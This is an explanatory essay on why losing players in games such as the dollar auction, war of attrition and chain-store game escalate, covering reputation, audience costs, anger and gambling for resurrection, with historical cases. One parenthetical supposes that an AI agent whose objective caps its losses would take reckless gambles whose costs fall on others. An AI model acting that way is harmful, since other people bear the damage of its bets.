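# Spite and escalation after defeat in games between people, programs and AI agents

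## What counts as defeat, concession and escalation, and the games used to study them

The economist Martin Shubik published the dollar auction game in 1971 as a model of how conflicts escalate. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the two highest bidders must both pay what they bid. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has just bid a dollar. If A quits, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and B gives up, she wins the dollar and loses only 5 cents. But B then faces the same choice with slightly larger amounts. Shubik played the game at parties and wrote that the two bidders together often paid between three and five dollars (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

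A player in A's position can give up, or pay more to keep fighting or to hurt the winner. Economists, biologists and psychologists have long studied that choice in people and animals. It now arises for software too. Ferraz and Houf (2026) point out in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* that algorithms already set prices against human rivals and bid against human advertisers.

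### The terms

Defeat is a point in a game after which a player expects less than it expected at the start, or has lost the prize for good. A, who has bid 95 cents against a bid of a dollar, is defeated in the first, milder sense. She hoped for a profit and the best she can now do is lose 5 cents, but she could still win the bill. If her money runs out, she can no longer win it, and the argument for giving up is much stronger.

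Concession means giving up the prize, or some ground, to avoid further payments or harm. Escalation means paying more, or imposing more harm, than in the previous move instead of conceding. Raising a bid from 5 to 15 cents is therefore escalation, just as raising it from 95 cents to $1.05 is, though the first raise may turn out to be a good idea. Psychologists use a narrower term, "escalation of commitment", which Ferraz and Houf define as the tendency to keep investing in a contest after it stops being profitable. Their definition therefore covers only mistaken escalation. A high final price is weak evidence about losers in particular, because people in Ferraz and Houf's auction often raised their own bids while they were already ahead.

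Spite means wanting another player's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions, and being willing to accept a loss of one's own to cause it. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, by Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, uses the word in nearly this sense, for a desire to hurt opponents, possibly while also hurting oneself. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) uses a weaker notion. Its agents maximise their own payoff first and reduce other people's payoffs only when doing so doesn't lower their own, for example by pushing up the price that the winner of an auction pays when this doesn't change who wins. This weaker kind of spite can't explain why a player would continue a fight that lowers its own payoff.

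Retaliation means harming a player in response to harm it did, whatever the motive, if any. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) describes animals that can fight either ritually or dangerously, and reports that natural selection favours fighting ritually but escalating when an opponent does. An animal that escalated too readily would get hurt more often than its neighbours.

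Face-saving means avoiding a concession because of what observers would conclude from it.

These last three are easy to confuse because the same move can come from any of them. Suppose A bids $1.05, certain that B will answer with $1.10, and then quits. Her bid has cost each of them 10 cents and changed nothing else. Her motive may be spite, if she likes the thought of B paying more. It may be retaliation for B's last bid, which took the dollar away from her just as she was about to win it. Or it may be face-saving, if the whole party is watching and she doesn't want to be known as someone who backs down at a dollar. A single bid can also be all three at once, since retaliation depends on what came before the move, spite on what the player wants, and face-saving on who she thinks is watching. Someone who saw only the bid also couldn't rule out that A was less certain about B than she claimed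 and hoped he would quit.

### The rules of four games

In Waniek and colleagues' version of the two-player *dollar auction*, players with fixed budgets bid for a prize worth *s*. They take turns either bidding more than the other player's current bid or passing, and once someone has bid, a pass ends the auction. The higher bidder wins the prize, and both players pay their own bids. Some experiments don't use turns. In Ferraz and Houf's live version, either player may raise at any time, but only the one who is behind can stop.

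In the *war of attrition* the players compete in persistence, and time is what they spend. Maynard Smith had in mind two animals displaying at each other until one gives way. Each contestant chooses how much cost it will bear before retreating, say *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the one with the larger figure wins a prize worth *v*. The contest stops when the loser leaves, so both pay for the loser's time. If *m*₁ is the larger, the winner gets *v* − *m*₂ and the loser gets −*m*₂. (In the dollar auction, by contrast, each player pays her own bid.)

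The *ultimatum game* has two moves. A proposer offers a responder an amount *x* out of a sum *c*, in the notation of *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004), and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets *c* − *x* and the responder gets *x*. If the responder refuses, both get zero. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 out of 10 therefore gives up 2 to take 8 away from the proposer.

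In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for several rounds and see after each round what the other did. Defection alone doesn't show spite, because within any single round it earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A player who defects after a betrayal may be angry, or may only be trying to avoid being exploited again. Any loss to the defector comes from the cooperation that the two forgo in later rounds.

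### Why the textbook answer is to concede

Economists advise people to ignore sunk costs, which are gone whatever a player does next. This advice alone doesn't settle whether A should quit the dollar auction, although the usual moral is that she should. She also needs a view of what B will do next. If A ignores the 95 cents she has already bid, she is deciding whether to pay 10 cents more for a chance at a dollar, which is worth doing if the chance that B quits is better than one in ten. The calculation is the same when she has bid 5 cents against B's 10, so her position at 95 cents is no more desperate. If B is certain to answer, the 10 cents buy nothing except B's loss, and a player who cares only about her own money keeps them.

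Game theorists generalize the same argument by working backwards from the end of the game. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses the example of a monopolist facing a possible competitor. If the competitor stays out, the monopolist earns 300 and the competitor earns nothing. If the competitor enters, the monopolist can share the market, earning 50 while the competitor earns 40, or start a price war, earning 0 while the competitor loses 10. The monopolist would like to threaten a price war. But once the competitor has entered, the monopolist can no longer earn the 300, and fighting means giving up 50 to make the competitor 50 worse off. A monopolist that wants only profit will share the market. The competitor can predict this, so it ignores the threat and enters.

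A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy alone. "The competitor stays out, and the monopolist would fight if it came in" is a Nash equilibrium, since the monopolist never has to carry out its threat and so never loses money on a price war. A subgame perfect equilibrium meets a stricter condition, that no player would gain by changing its move at any point in the game, including points the players never reach. The threat fails this condition because the monopolist would gain by dropping the price war just after entry, so only "enter, then share" is subgame perfect. Rasmusen describes the idea behind subgame perfection as a blend of ignoring sunk costs and expecting everyone, oneself included, to choose again sensibly later on.

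Applied to the ultimatum game, the method gives a stark result. *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* solves the game by starting from the responder's choice and moving back to the offer. A selfish responder prefers any positive amount to zero and accepts, so the proposer offers next to nothing. (People don't play this way. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* counts the ultimatum game among the cases where subgame perfection with selfish players fails in the laboratory.)

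Rasmusen's other example, a weak lawsuit brought in the hope of a settlement, is closer to the position of someone already losing. Suppose the plaintiff has spent 10 on filing the suit and the defendant has refused to settle. A trial would cost the plaintiff another 50 and give her a one-in-ten chance of winning 200, worth 20 on average. Giving up leaves her at −10 and going to trial leaves her at −40 on average, so she gives up. She would do the same whether the trial would cost the defendant 50 or 5,000, because her calculation doesn't include the defendant's costs. This is the textbook case for conceding, because a selfish player in a final encounter has no reason to pay anything for someone else's loss.

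The conclusion depends on when the plaintiff pays her costs. If she pays her lawyer a nonrefundable 50 in advance, giving up leaves her at −60 and going to trial leaves her at −40. She would therefore fight, and the defendant, who can see this, has reason to settle. Paying early doesn't improve her chances in court, but it means she can no longer save the lawyer's fee by conceding.

Theory can also allow for escalation between rational bidders. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found that rational bidders with limited budgets would never bid against each other, but this result depends on his assumptions. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, returned to Shubik's original rules and found many subgame perfect equilibria. Some depend on branches of the game in which two bidders escalate until they have used up everything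 they stood to gain, although in no equilibrium does the auctioneer's expected revenue exceed the value of the prize. *The risk of divergence* (2015) argues that two rational bidders may raise each other forever in a version with no last move from which to reason backwards.

The war of attrition has a similar result. Maynard Smith showed that no fixed stopping point is stable, because a population that always quits at the same moment can be invaded by a strategy that waits slightly longer or, if that moment comes late enough, by one that never fights. The stable strategy is to choose the stopping point at random, with probability density (1/*v*)e^(−*x*/*v*), where *v* is the value of the prize and *x* is the loss a contestant will accept before quitting. Each contestant then wins the prize half the time, but fighting takes away *v*/2 on average, so the expected gain is zero. Spite isn't needed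 to explain the frequent fighting in such a population.

While the prize is still open, a selfish player may reasonably gamble on her rival giving way first. The prediction that she should concede applies only once the prize is out of reach and nothing further depends on the outcome. If she still harms her rival at her own expense at that stage, her behavior needs explaining.

### Four explanations and what would tell them apart

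One explanation is that the loser escalates to protect a reputation, accepting a further loss now to deter future opponents or the same one. If so, escalation should stop when nobody is watching and the two won't meet again. Another is that the loser has little left to lose, so most of the extra damage from a failed gamble falls on someone else, as it does when a bidder uses borrowed money she could never repay. Escalation should then stop if the loser bears all further losses herself. A third is that the loser wants to harm the rival for its own sake. She should then do less harm as each unit of it takes more from her own payoff. The last is that the loser is frustrated, meaning that she has fallen well short of the payoff she first expected, and blames someone for it. A loss she expected from the start should then produce little escalation.

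The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts about escalation when one condition changes at a time.

| Explanation | Nobody watches, no further meeting | Loser bears all further losses | Harming the rival costs more | Loser expected the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Stops | Continues | Continues until the cost exceeds what the reputation is worth | Continues |
| Little left to lose | Continues | Stops | Continues if someone else bears the added cost | Continues |
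| Values the rival's loss | Continues | Continues | Falls as the price rises | Continues |
| Frustration and blame | Continues | Continues | Falls as the price rises | Mostly stops |

The price column reveals the least about a player's motive by itself. Players who are frustrated, have a standing taste for harm, or are guarding a reputation may all cut back when harm becomes more expensive. A standing taste for harm differs in that it also persists under the other three changes. Price is still worth varying, because a player who ignores it entirely is probably either spending someone else's money or not following the game.

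The second row also has a gap, because having little to lose removes a reason to stop but doesn't give a reason to continue. A bankrupt bidder might as well raise if her rival might quit. If the rival is certain not to quit, she is indifferent between raising and stopping, so going out of her way to harm the rival suggests one of the other motives.

The results of experiments designed for other purposes often fit several explanations for escalation. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, each pair played 30 rounds together, so a loser who kept raising in round 3 might have been spiteful, or might have been teaching the other player to give way in round 4. Teaching would have been useless only in the final round, and only if the players knew it was the last.

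## The view that escalation protects a reputation

A bidder who loses round 3 of a 30-round auction still has 27 rounds to play against the same rival, so raising once more may benefit her even if she expects to lose money on that raise. On this view, the raise is an investment whose value depends on how much trouble it prevents in later rounds.

### What a reputation has to be worth

Suppose a rival has just taken something from a player, who can retaliate at a cost of 2 to herself. If she does, then at each later meeting she has a 0.5 chance of avoiding a loss of 3 that she would otherwise suffer, which saves her 1.5 per meeting on average. She discounts the future by 0.8 a round, so a gain one round away is worth 0.8 of the same gain now. (One reason might be a one-in-five chance after each round that the two never meet again.) If the meetings have no fixed end, the benefit of retaliating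 is

1.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1.5 × 4 = 6.

She gives up 2 to gain 6, so she retaliates. In general, suppose a player gives up *k* to retaliate, and this prevents a loss of *L* with probability *p* at each later meeting. If the discount factor is *d*, retaliation is worthwhile whenever *k* < *pLd*/(1 − *d*). With the other numbers unchanged, she should not retaliate if *p* is below 1/6, or if *d* is below about 0.57.

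If the last meeting is known in advance, the benefit of retaliating falls from 2.16 with two meetings still to come to 1.2 with one and 0 in the last. Even if retaliation works as well as she hopes, she should stop retaliating one meeting before the end.

The rival's loss is not a term in the formula. It matters only through *p*, since a rival who has been hurt badly may be more careful next time. A player who cares only about her reputation should therefore look for the retaliation that works with the least loss to herself, and she has no reason to cause harm that nobody can trace to her.

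The weak point in this argument is *p*. The rival knows that retaliating lowers her payoff by 2, so it is unclear why he should expect her to retaliate again because she did so once.

### The chain-store problem

The economist Reinhard Selten raised this difficulty in 1978 with the chain-store game, which repeats Rasmusen's price war in one market after another. A monopolist meets a series of possible competitors, one at a time, and each sees what happened earlier. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the payoffs for each meeting. A competitor that stays out earns 0 and leaves the monopolist with *a*, which is more than 1. If it enters and the monopolist shares the market, the competitor earns *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the monopolist earns 0. If the monopolist starts a price war, the competitor gets *b* − 1 and the monopolist gets −1.

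Every competitor enters and the monopolist shares every market if they reason backward from the last one, even though fighting the first few competitors seems an obvious way to scare off the rest. The last competitor has no successors to scare, so the monopolist will share with it. The second-to-last competitor can work this out. Fighting it would lower the monopolist's payoff by 1 without changing what happens in the last market, so the monopolist shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

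Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is strange, because even if the monopolist had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still confidently expect it to share. They trace the problem to common knowledge. Everyone knows that fighting is unprofitable, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, so a competitor can learn nothing from the monopolist's past behavior.

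Kreps and Wilson allow for a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting, perhaps because it has unusually low costs or an owner who enjoys being tough. In an example with *b* = 1/2, competitors at first put the chance of a strong monopolist at 1/10. A competitor gains 1/2 if the monopolist shares and loses 1/2 if the monopolist fights, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/2.

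A strong monopolist always fights, so an ordinary one that shares even once reveals that it is ordinary. Every later competitor then enters, and the monopolist earns nothing for the rest of the game. While many markets remain, this is much worse than losing 1 in a price war, so the ordinary monopolist would fight too. The competitors expect this and stay out, so no price war happens.

Deterrence starts to fail only when three competitors are left. An ordinary monopolist would now fight with probability 1/3, so the first of the three expects a fight with probability 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/3) = 0.4, and it enters. If the monopolist fights, the next competitor raises its estimate that the monopolist is strong from 1/10 to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. That makes it indifferent between entering and staying out, and in equilibrium it stays out with probability 1/*a*. The monopolist gains *a* if it stays out, so the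 expected gain from the fight is 1, which equals the loss from fighting. In the last market an ordinary monopolist always shares.

Far smaller doubts have the same effect. With *b* = 1/2, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong keeps competitors out as long as more than ten of them remain, because halving that chance ends deterrence only one market earlier. The monopolist's patience matters more than the size of the doubt. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary monopolist gives in at the first entry if its discount factor is below 1/(*a* + 1), which is the earlier deterrence condition. Below that figure, even a gain of *a* in every later market is worth less than the 1 lost in a price war.

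Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by giving competitors a slightly different doubt about the monopolist. In their version, fighting is never profitable in a single market, but competitors can't quite rule out that the monopolist follows a simple rule of always fighting. A reputation is then worth more when more markets remain and when the firm gives more weight to the future. The monopolist only has to make entry less profitable than a competitor's other options, not drive anyone out. Their historical examples include the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used to undercut new rivals in the early twentieth century, though Milgrom and Roberts admit it's hard to tell whether the companies had future rivals in mind.

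The chain-store game gives a losing player a definite reason to retaliate, in place of the unexplained *p*. Observers can't tell her from someone who likes retaliating, and a single concession would show them that she doesn't. If this is her reason, she should fight hardest early on and become less reliable as the end approaches. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that deterrence can survive even if every competitor knows the monopolist is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

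But a reputation that works this well leads to very little fighting. Milgrom and Roberts show that as the competitors' doubts shrink towards zero, so does the chance that any fight takes place, although the chance that a fight would deter the next competitor stays above zero. Long and expensive fights are easier to explain if both sides have a reputation to lose.

### Two players who might both be stubborn

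When the monopolist is also unsure about the competitor, each side has a reason to hold out a little longer, hoping the other will give up. Kreps and Wilson show that the result closely resembles the war of attrition.

Suppose each player wants a prize worth *V* and loses *c* per unit of time by staying in. A player is willing to quit at a random moment only if she is indifferent between quitting now and waiting slightly longer. If she waits for a short time *dt*, she loses *c dt*. If her rival quits at rate *q*, she wins the prize in that time with probability *q dt*, so her expected gain is *Vq dt*. The loss and the expected gain are equal when *q* = *c*/*V*. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) derives the quitting rate this way.

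If both players quit at rate *c*/*V*, the fight ends at rate 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) on average. Both incur the cost *c* throughout, so their combined cost averages 2*c* × *V*/(2*c*) = *V*, the whole value of the prize, as in Maynard Smith's version. For a prize of 10 and a cost of 1 per day, the fight lasts five days and costs each player 5, on average. The quitting rate is constant, so two players who have fought for twenty days are in the same position as on the first day, and a long fight isn't evidence that either has become angrier or more determined.

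Oddly, when the players value the prize differently, the one who values it less is more likely to win in this equilibrium. Each player's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent between quitting and continuing, so it depends on how much the other values the prize. In Levin's example, the cost is 1 and the prize is worth 5 to the first player and 10 to the second. The first player quits at rate 1/10 and the second at rate 1/5, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for the first player to quit immediately, which is also an equilibrium.

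Two other papers give further reasons to treat the prediction that fighting will use up the whole prize as uncertain. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that the game generally has a continuum of equilibria when each side has private information. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, find that no equilibrium involves random quitting if the payoffs from fighting fluctuate and the two players would get different amounts from quitting.

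A small chance that a player is truly stubborn removes much of this ambiguity. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two people dividing a sum of money, each of whom may be stubborn, demanding a fixed share and never taking less. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn too. Neither player wants to stop pretending first, because whoever does ends up accepting the other's demand.

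Levin (2006), in notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives formulas for a simplified version. To put numbers into them, suppose both players demand 60 percent, each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, and an ordinary player discounts the future at 10 percent a week. A player who concedes now gets 40 percent. If she waits, she loses 4 points a week, but she gains an extra 20 points if the other player concedes first. For her to be indifferent between waiting and conceding, the other player must concede at a rate of 4/20 = 0.2 a week.

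Stubborn players never concede, so someone who holds out looks more and more stubborn. The probability that a player who is still holding out is stubborn rises from 1 percent at the start to about 7 percent after ten weeks and 55 percent after twenty. By 23 weeks every ordinary player has conceded, so the probability is 100 percent. With probability 1 in 10,000, both players are stubborn and they never agree. An ordinary player expects the equivalent of 40 percent, the same as she would have got by conceding on the first day. Delay wastes the remaining 20 percent.

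The result is very different when the players are unequal. If one of them discounts at 20 percent a week instead of 10, she concedes immediately with probability 0.9. If the chance that each player is stubborn is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, that probability rises to 0.99. The less patient player can see that she would lose a contest of pretending to be stubborn, so she usually doesn't enter one. Except when the players are exactly matched, as in the first example, a tiny chance of stubbornness therefore determines who gives in and causes very little fighting.

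People seem to understand at least part of this. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran the Abreu and Gul game in the laboratory with stubborn types built in, and their subjects imitated those types. If losers keep fighting to protect a reputation for stubbornness, long fights should occur mainly between players who are about equally patient and credible, and a clearly weaker player should usually concede at the start.

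### Audiences and face

In the war of attrition, quitting carries no greater penalty on the twentieth day than on the first, but people who have taken a public stand often feel that it does. A bidder at Shubik's party who keeps going at a dollar to avoid a reputation for backing down may find it harder to stop at two dollars, with everyone now watching.

The political scientist James Fearon built this idea into a model of international crises in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Two leaders confront each other in public, and either can attack, escalate or give way at any time. A leader who gives way loses support at home, and this loss, which Fearon calls an "audience cost", grows the longer the confrontation lasts. He separates it from the loss of the disputed territory itself, which is the same whenever the leader gives it up.

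Suppose a war would leave a leader 30 points worse off than giving up the territory, and each week of confrontation adds 5 points to what she would suffer at home for backing down. She would rather concede for the first six weeks and fight after that, even though the territory itself wasn't worth a war. Her adversary has a reason to concede if he sees that she has passed this point and he hasn't. If both have passed it, they fight.

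In Fearon's account, face-saving has two effects. A leader who isn't prepared to fight will hesitate to make public threats, so making them is a sign of resolve. Making them can also create resolve that she didn't have before. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and he expects this to give democracies an advantage. He also concludes that the publicly known balance of military power has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account when they decided to start one.

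Thomas Schelling had earlier described the same tactic in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schelling also saw that a person can lose face without having made a threat. In a 1966 passage quoted in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), he wrote that anyone who declines a public invitation to play chicken has already played.

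Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They think that leaders mostly avoid commitments they can't back out of. Threats tend to be vague about what will happen and when. A leader who wants to back down can say that the adversary's action wasn't the kind she had warned about, or that some minor sanction has already carried out the threat. Snyder and Borghard also found no case in which a public that opposed a tough policy punished its leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. They add that authoritarian adversaries often don't see a democratic leader's threats in the way the theory requires.

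A defender of audience costs can reply that these costs are hard to observe in the cases where they matter. A leader whom the public would punish severely for bluffing doesn't bluff, so historians seldom see the punishment. Because of this problem, Snyder and Borghard examined how leaders reasoned during each crisis instead of only counting who lost office. Their negative result is therefore fairly strong evidence against the narrow theory, in which the public punishes leaders whose actions don't match their words.

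The paper is weaker evidence against face-saving in general, because one of its reasons for doubting audience costs is that publics care about national honor and a reputation for resolve whether or not the leader has made a threat. This sounds a lot like the situation of Schelling's unwilling driver. A leader may be reluctant to concede from the start, and avoiding threats won't protect her from public disapproval if she does.

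An early bargaining experiment by the psychologist Bert Brown (1968) tested face more directly. A rival first exploited the players, and then an audience told some of them that they had looked foolish and weak. These players retaliated more severely than players who had received kinder comments, even though doing so cost them more money. The experiment shows that an audience's opinion of a loser can change how much she will pay to retaliate, but it doesn't completely isolate face, because the comments may have angered the players as well as threatened their standing.

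### Anger as a commitment

Schelling's driver commits himself by removing his steering wheel, but most losers have no such device. *Credible Threats* (2025) points out that Schelling took the power to commit for granted. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank (1988) proposed that emotions supply this power. An angry person carries out a threat she would drop if she stopped to calculate, and other people know this about her.

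*Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019) uses a small ultimatum game to show how a readiness to retaliate can benefit a player. A proposer can split 4 evenly, 2 each, or offer 1 and keep 3. A calm responder accepts 1, since refusing would leave both with nothing. But if the responder refuses the low offer with probability *r*, the proposer averages 3(1 − *r*) from it, which is less than 2 when *r* is above 1/3. The proposer then does better by splitting evenly, so a responder with a bad enough temper gets 2 instead of 1 without having to refuse anything.

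Battigalli and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which one player moves and the other responds. In equilibrium, a responder who is prone to anger earns at least as much money as one who isn't. Their definition of anger depends on what the responder expected to get. The result assumes that the proposer knows whether the responder is prone to anger. If he doesn't, he makes the low offer, and an angry responder refuses it and ends up with 1 less than if she had accepted.

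So anger has to be visible in advance, and an experiment in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) suggests that it can be. Proposers in an ultimatum game received a written threat with a film clip of a face. When the threat was a demand for 70 percent of the money, which wasn't very believable, they offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral. When the demand was for an even split, which was believable anyway, the expression made no difference. This is what we would expect if anger works by making threats credible. If the proposers had only wanted to calm an angry person down, the expression should have mattered for both demands.

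People also have a reason to fake visible anger. Collins, in *Emotions*, gives the example of Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", which was meant to make the North Vietnamese think he was capable of anything. Like Kreps and Wilson's ordinary monopolist, Nixon was trying to pass for a type that doesn't mind the losses from fighting. Such a bluff works only while enough people really are that type, or while opponents can't tell the difference.

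### Retaliation that nobody will hear about

The main objection to this view is that people retaliate even when nobody can learn of it. In anonymous experiments, many subjects give up money to punish someone they will interact with only once. By the deterrence calculation, punishment has no benefit in that situation, so it should not be worth spending any money on.

The usual reply is that people acquired the disposition to retaliate in a world of repeated dealings, and that it persists even when an experimenter promises anonymity. Battigalli and colleagues note that their result fits an argument by Sell and colleagues (2009), who hold that natural selection shaped anger because it settles bargaining conflicts in the angry person's favor. On this account, retaliation benefits the angry person on average, though not in every encounter.

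In the deterrence calculation, a person who retaliates gives up 2 and gains 6 if the encounter has a future. Such a disposition could therefore survive among people who can't tell which encounters have a future, since they should retaliate every time if more than a third do. Someone who could tell reliably would do better by retaliating only in those encounters. The reply therefore needs people to be bad at recognizing encounters without a future, or unable to control their anger when they do recognize them. Both are plausible, but the anonymity of an experiment is about as clear a signal as anyone could receive that an encounter has no future.

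Under this reply, reputation explains where the disposition to retaliate came from, but no longer what the loser wants when she retaliates. She may want the rival to suffer, or be angry about what he did, and an observer of a single anonymous encounter couldn't distinguish her from someone who had never had a reputation to protect. Her history might still reveal the difference. If repeated dealings produced the disposition, it should be stronger in people whose daily lives reward toughness, and it should weaken in someone who spends a long time among strangers. A learning program that had only ever played single anonymous games shouldn't have acquired it.

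## The view that a losing player has little left to lose

A loser with no reputation to protect and no ill will towards the winner may still have a reason to fight on if somebody else will pay for most of the damage. Suppose a win is worth 10 to her, an ordinary defeat −10 and a disaster −100. She is losing, and can either concede or try a gamble that wins with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends in disaster. If she bears all the losses, the gamble is worth

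0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89

on average, so she should concede and take the −10. But if her own loss can't go beyond 10, perhaps because that is all she owns, the gamble is worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

to her, and gambling is better. The difference of 81 falls on other people. The usual name for this is "gambling for resurrection": taking a bad bet when losing, because the loser doesn't bear the extra loss if it fails.

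The gamble's worst outcome for her is the same as the certain result of conceding, so even an extremely cautious person would take it. (For the same reason, making an AI agent averse to risk won't stop it from gambling if its objective has this kind of limit.) The size of the disaster doesn't matter to her, so the gamble is still worth −8 to her even if the disaster is set at −10,000.

The limit on her losses has to be low, though. If the most she can lose is *F*, the gamble is worth 1 − 0.9*F*, which beats conceding only when *F* is below about 12.2. If she could lose 15, she should concede. She should also concede if the most she can lose is 10 but conceding would lose her only 7. The argument therefore applies only when conceding is nearly as bad as the worst possible outcome.

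An objective that counts only wins and losses creates the same floor. If a win scores 1 and any loss scores 0, conceding scores 0 and the gamble scores 0.1 on average, whatever damage it does. A game program trained only to maximise its chance of winning is in this position. So were some American students in an investment contest that The Japan Times (2021) describes. Each team started with an imaginary $500,000, and the one with the highest profit after a month won a cash prize. The 2015 winners beat 475 other entrants by turning their money into $1.3 million. They knew nothing about finance, but noticed that losing everything wouldn't matter, so they decided to take as much risk as possible. They weren't behind when they decided this, so a floor under losses can encourage gambling from the start.

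### Leaders who expect to lose office

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applies the idea to war. A head of state knows more than the public about whether a war is a good idea, so the public has to judge her by the result. Removing leaders who lose wars deters leaders from starting reckless ones. But a leader who is already losing knows that she will lose office if she stops, so she may continue a war that a well-informed public would end. The public can't easily fix this by being more forgiving, because that would weaken the deterrent against reckless wars.

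A defeated leader can face worse than losing office. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) compares what leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes can expect after a war. How much a losing leader still has to lose depends on how much worse the punishment is for a large defeat than for a small one. A leader who would retire after a small defeat but go to prison after a large one has plenty left to lose, while one who would go to prison either way does not. Goemans expects leaders of mixed regimes to have particular trouble backing out for this reason.

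*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that the problem doesn't depend on the leader knowing more than the public. In its model, two countries divide something between them, and a leader cares only about staying in office. Each of her *n* potential supporters backs her with a probability that rises with her country's share, and she needs more than half of them. If that probability equals the share *x*, her chance of staying in office is roughly Φ[√*n*(*x* − 1/2)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve is S-shaped and is steepest where she needs just a little more support.

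With 200 potential supporters, a leader whose country expects a share of 40 percent has an 8 percent chance of staying in office. If she instead takes a gamble with a two-thirds chance of getting 60 percent and a one-third chance of getting nothing, her country's expected share is still 40 percent, but her chance of staying in office rises to 61 percent. A leader whose country already expects 60 percent has a 92 percent chance of staying in office. A gamble with an even chance of 40 or 80 percent would reduce that to 54 percent, so she should refuse it. The same leader can therefore be reckless when losing and cautious when winning, even if her attitude to risk stays the same.

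The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering better terms. In Goemans and Fey's model, whether it does depends on how much each leader needs. Suppose that, for an even chance of staying in office, the winner needs half of what is in dispute and the loser needs two-thirds. No division gives both that much, and with enough supporters on each side the loser gambles. If the loser needs only 40 percent, they settle. The public could also prevent the gamble by promising to keep a leader who accepts a bad peace, but nobody would believe the promise, since the public has no reason to keep her once the war is over.

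Their historical example is Germany's decision on January 9, 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. The German leaders thought they would lose a long war, and that a peace without conquests or reparations would bring down the monarchy, because they needed something to give the working classes and were unwilling to give them political reform. (British leaders expected to win and were willing to extend the vote.) The submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken, they asked what position he expected to be in by autumn if Germany hadn't used its submarines properly.

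These exchanges are good evidence that the leaders saw the danger and went ahead because they thought an ordinary defeat was intolerable, but weaker evidence that anyone thought the plan was bad for Germany. The navy promised to weaken Britain before American help could arrive, and someone who believed this might have supported the plan purely out of patriotism.

Goemans and Fey also consider whether Germany was trying to demonstrate its resolve. They reject this explanation because Germany had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916, so Britain would have learned nothing new from a third. Their argument isn't entirely convincing, since Germany had backed down both times, and a government with that record has more reason to demonstrate resolve. They admit that one case can't replace a test on a large number of wars.

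A leader with little left to lose is about as well off after a failed gamble as she was before it, so she has the same reason to try another. Goemans and Fey suggest that this explains a series of German decisions, from the Verdun offensive of 1916 to the offensives of 1918, when the army launched four more after the first failed.

### Evidence from other wars

In a doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Prorok tested the idea on civil wars between 1980 and 2010. She compared leaders whom people held responsible for the war with leaders who could more easily escape blame. Those held responsible made fewer concessions and were less likely to end the war. Their wars were also more likely to finish in total defeat or a major victory. This last result is the strongest evidence for the idea, because stubbornness alone would make wars longer without necessarily making their outcomes more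 extreme.

Some leaders face a greater risk of punishment than others. According to Croco and Weeks, in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, the effect of a war's outcome on a leader's time in office depends on whether people blame her for the war and whether the country's institutions make it possible to remove her. A dictator whom nobody can remove may be able to accept a moderate defeat. The argument can also apply to generals. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, argue that a general who expects severe punishment if he loses his post may seek a decisive battle whether or not conditions favor him.

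One objection is that leaders can often blame someone else. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that replacing the foreign minister shortens wars that end in defeat, and they conclude that leaders don't necessarily have to keep fighting to avoid punishment at home. In the worked example, this is like a player losing 7 instead of 10 by conceding. But the finding doesn't show that leaders escape punishment, and some may have replaced the minister because they had already decided to make peace.

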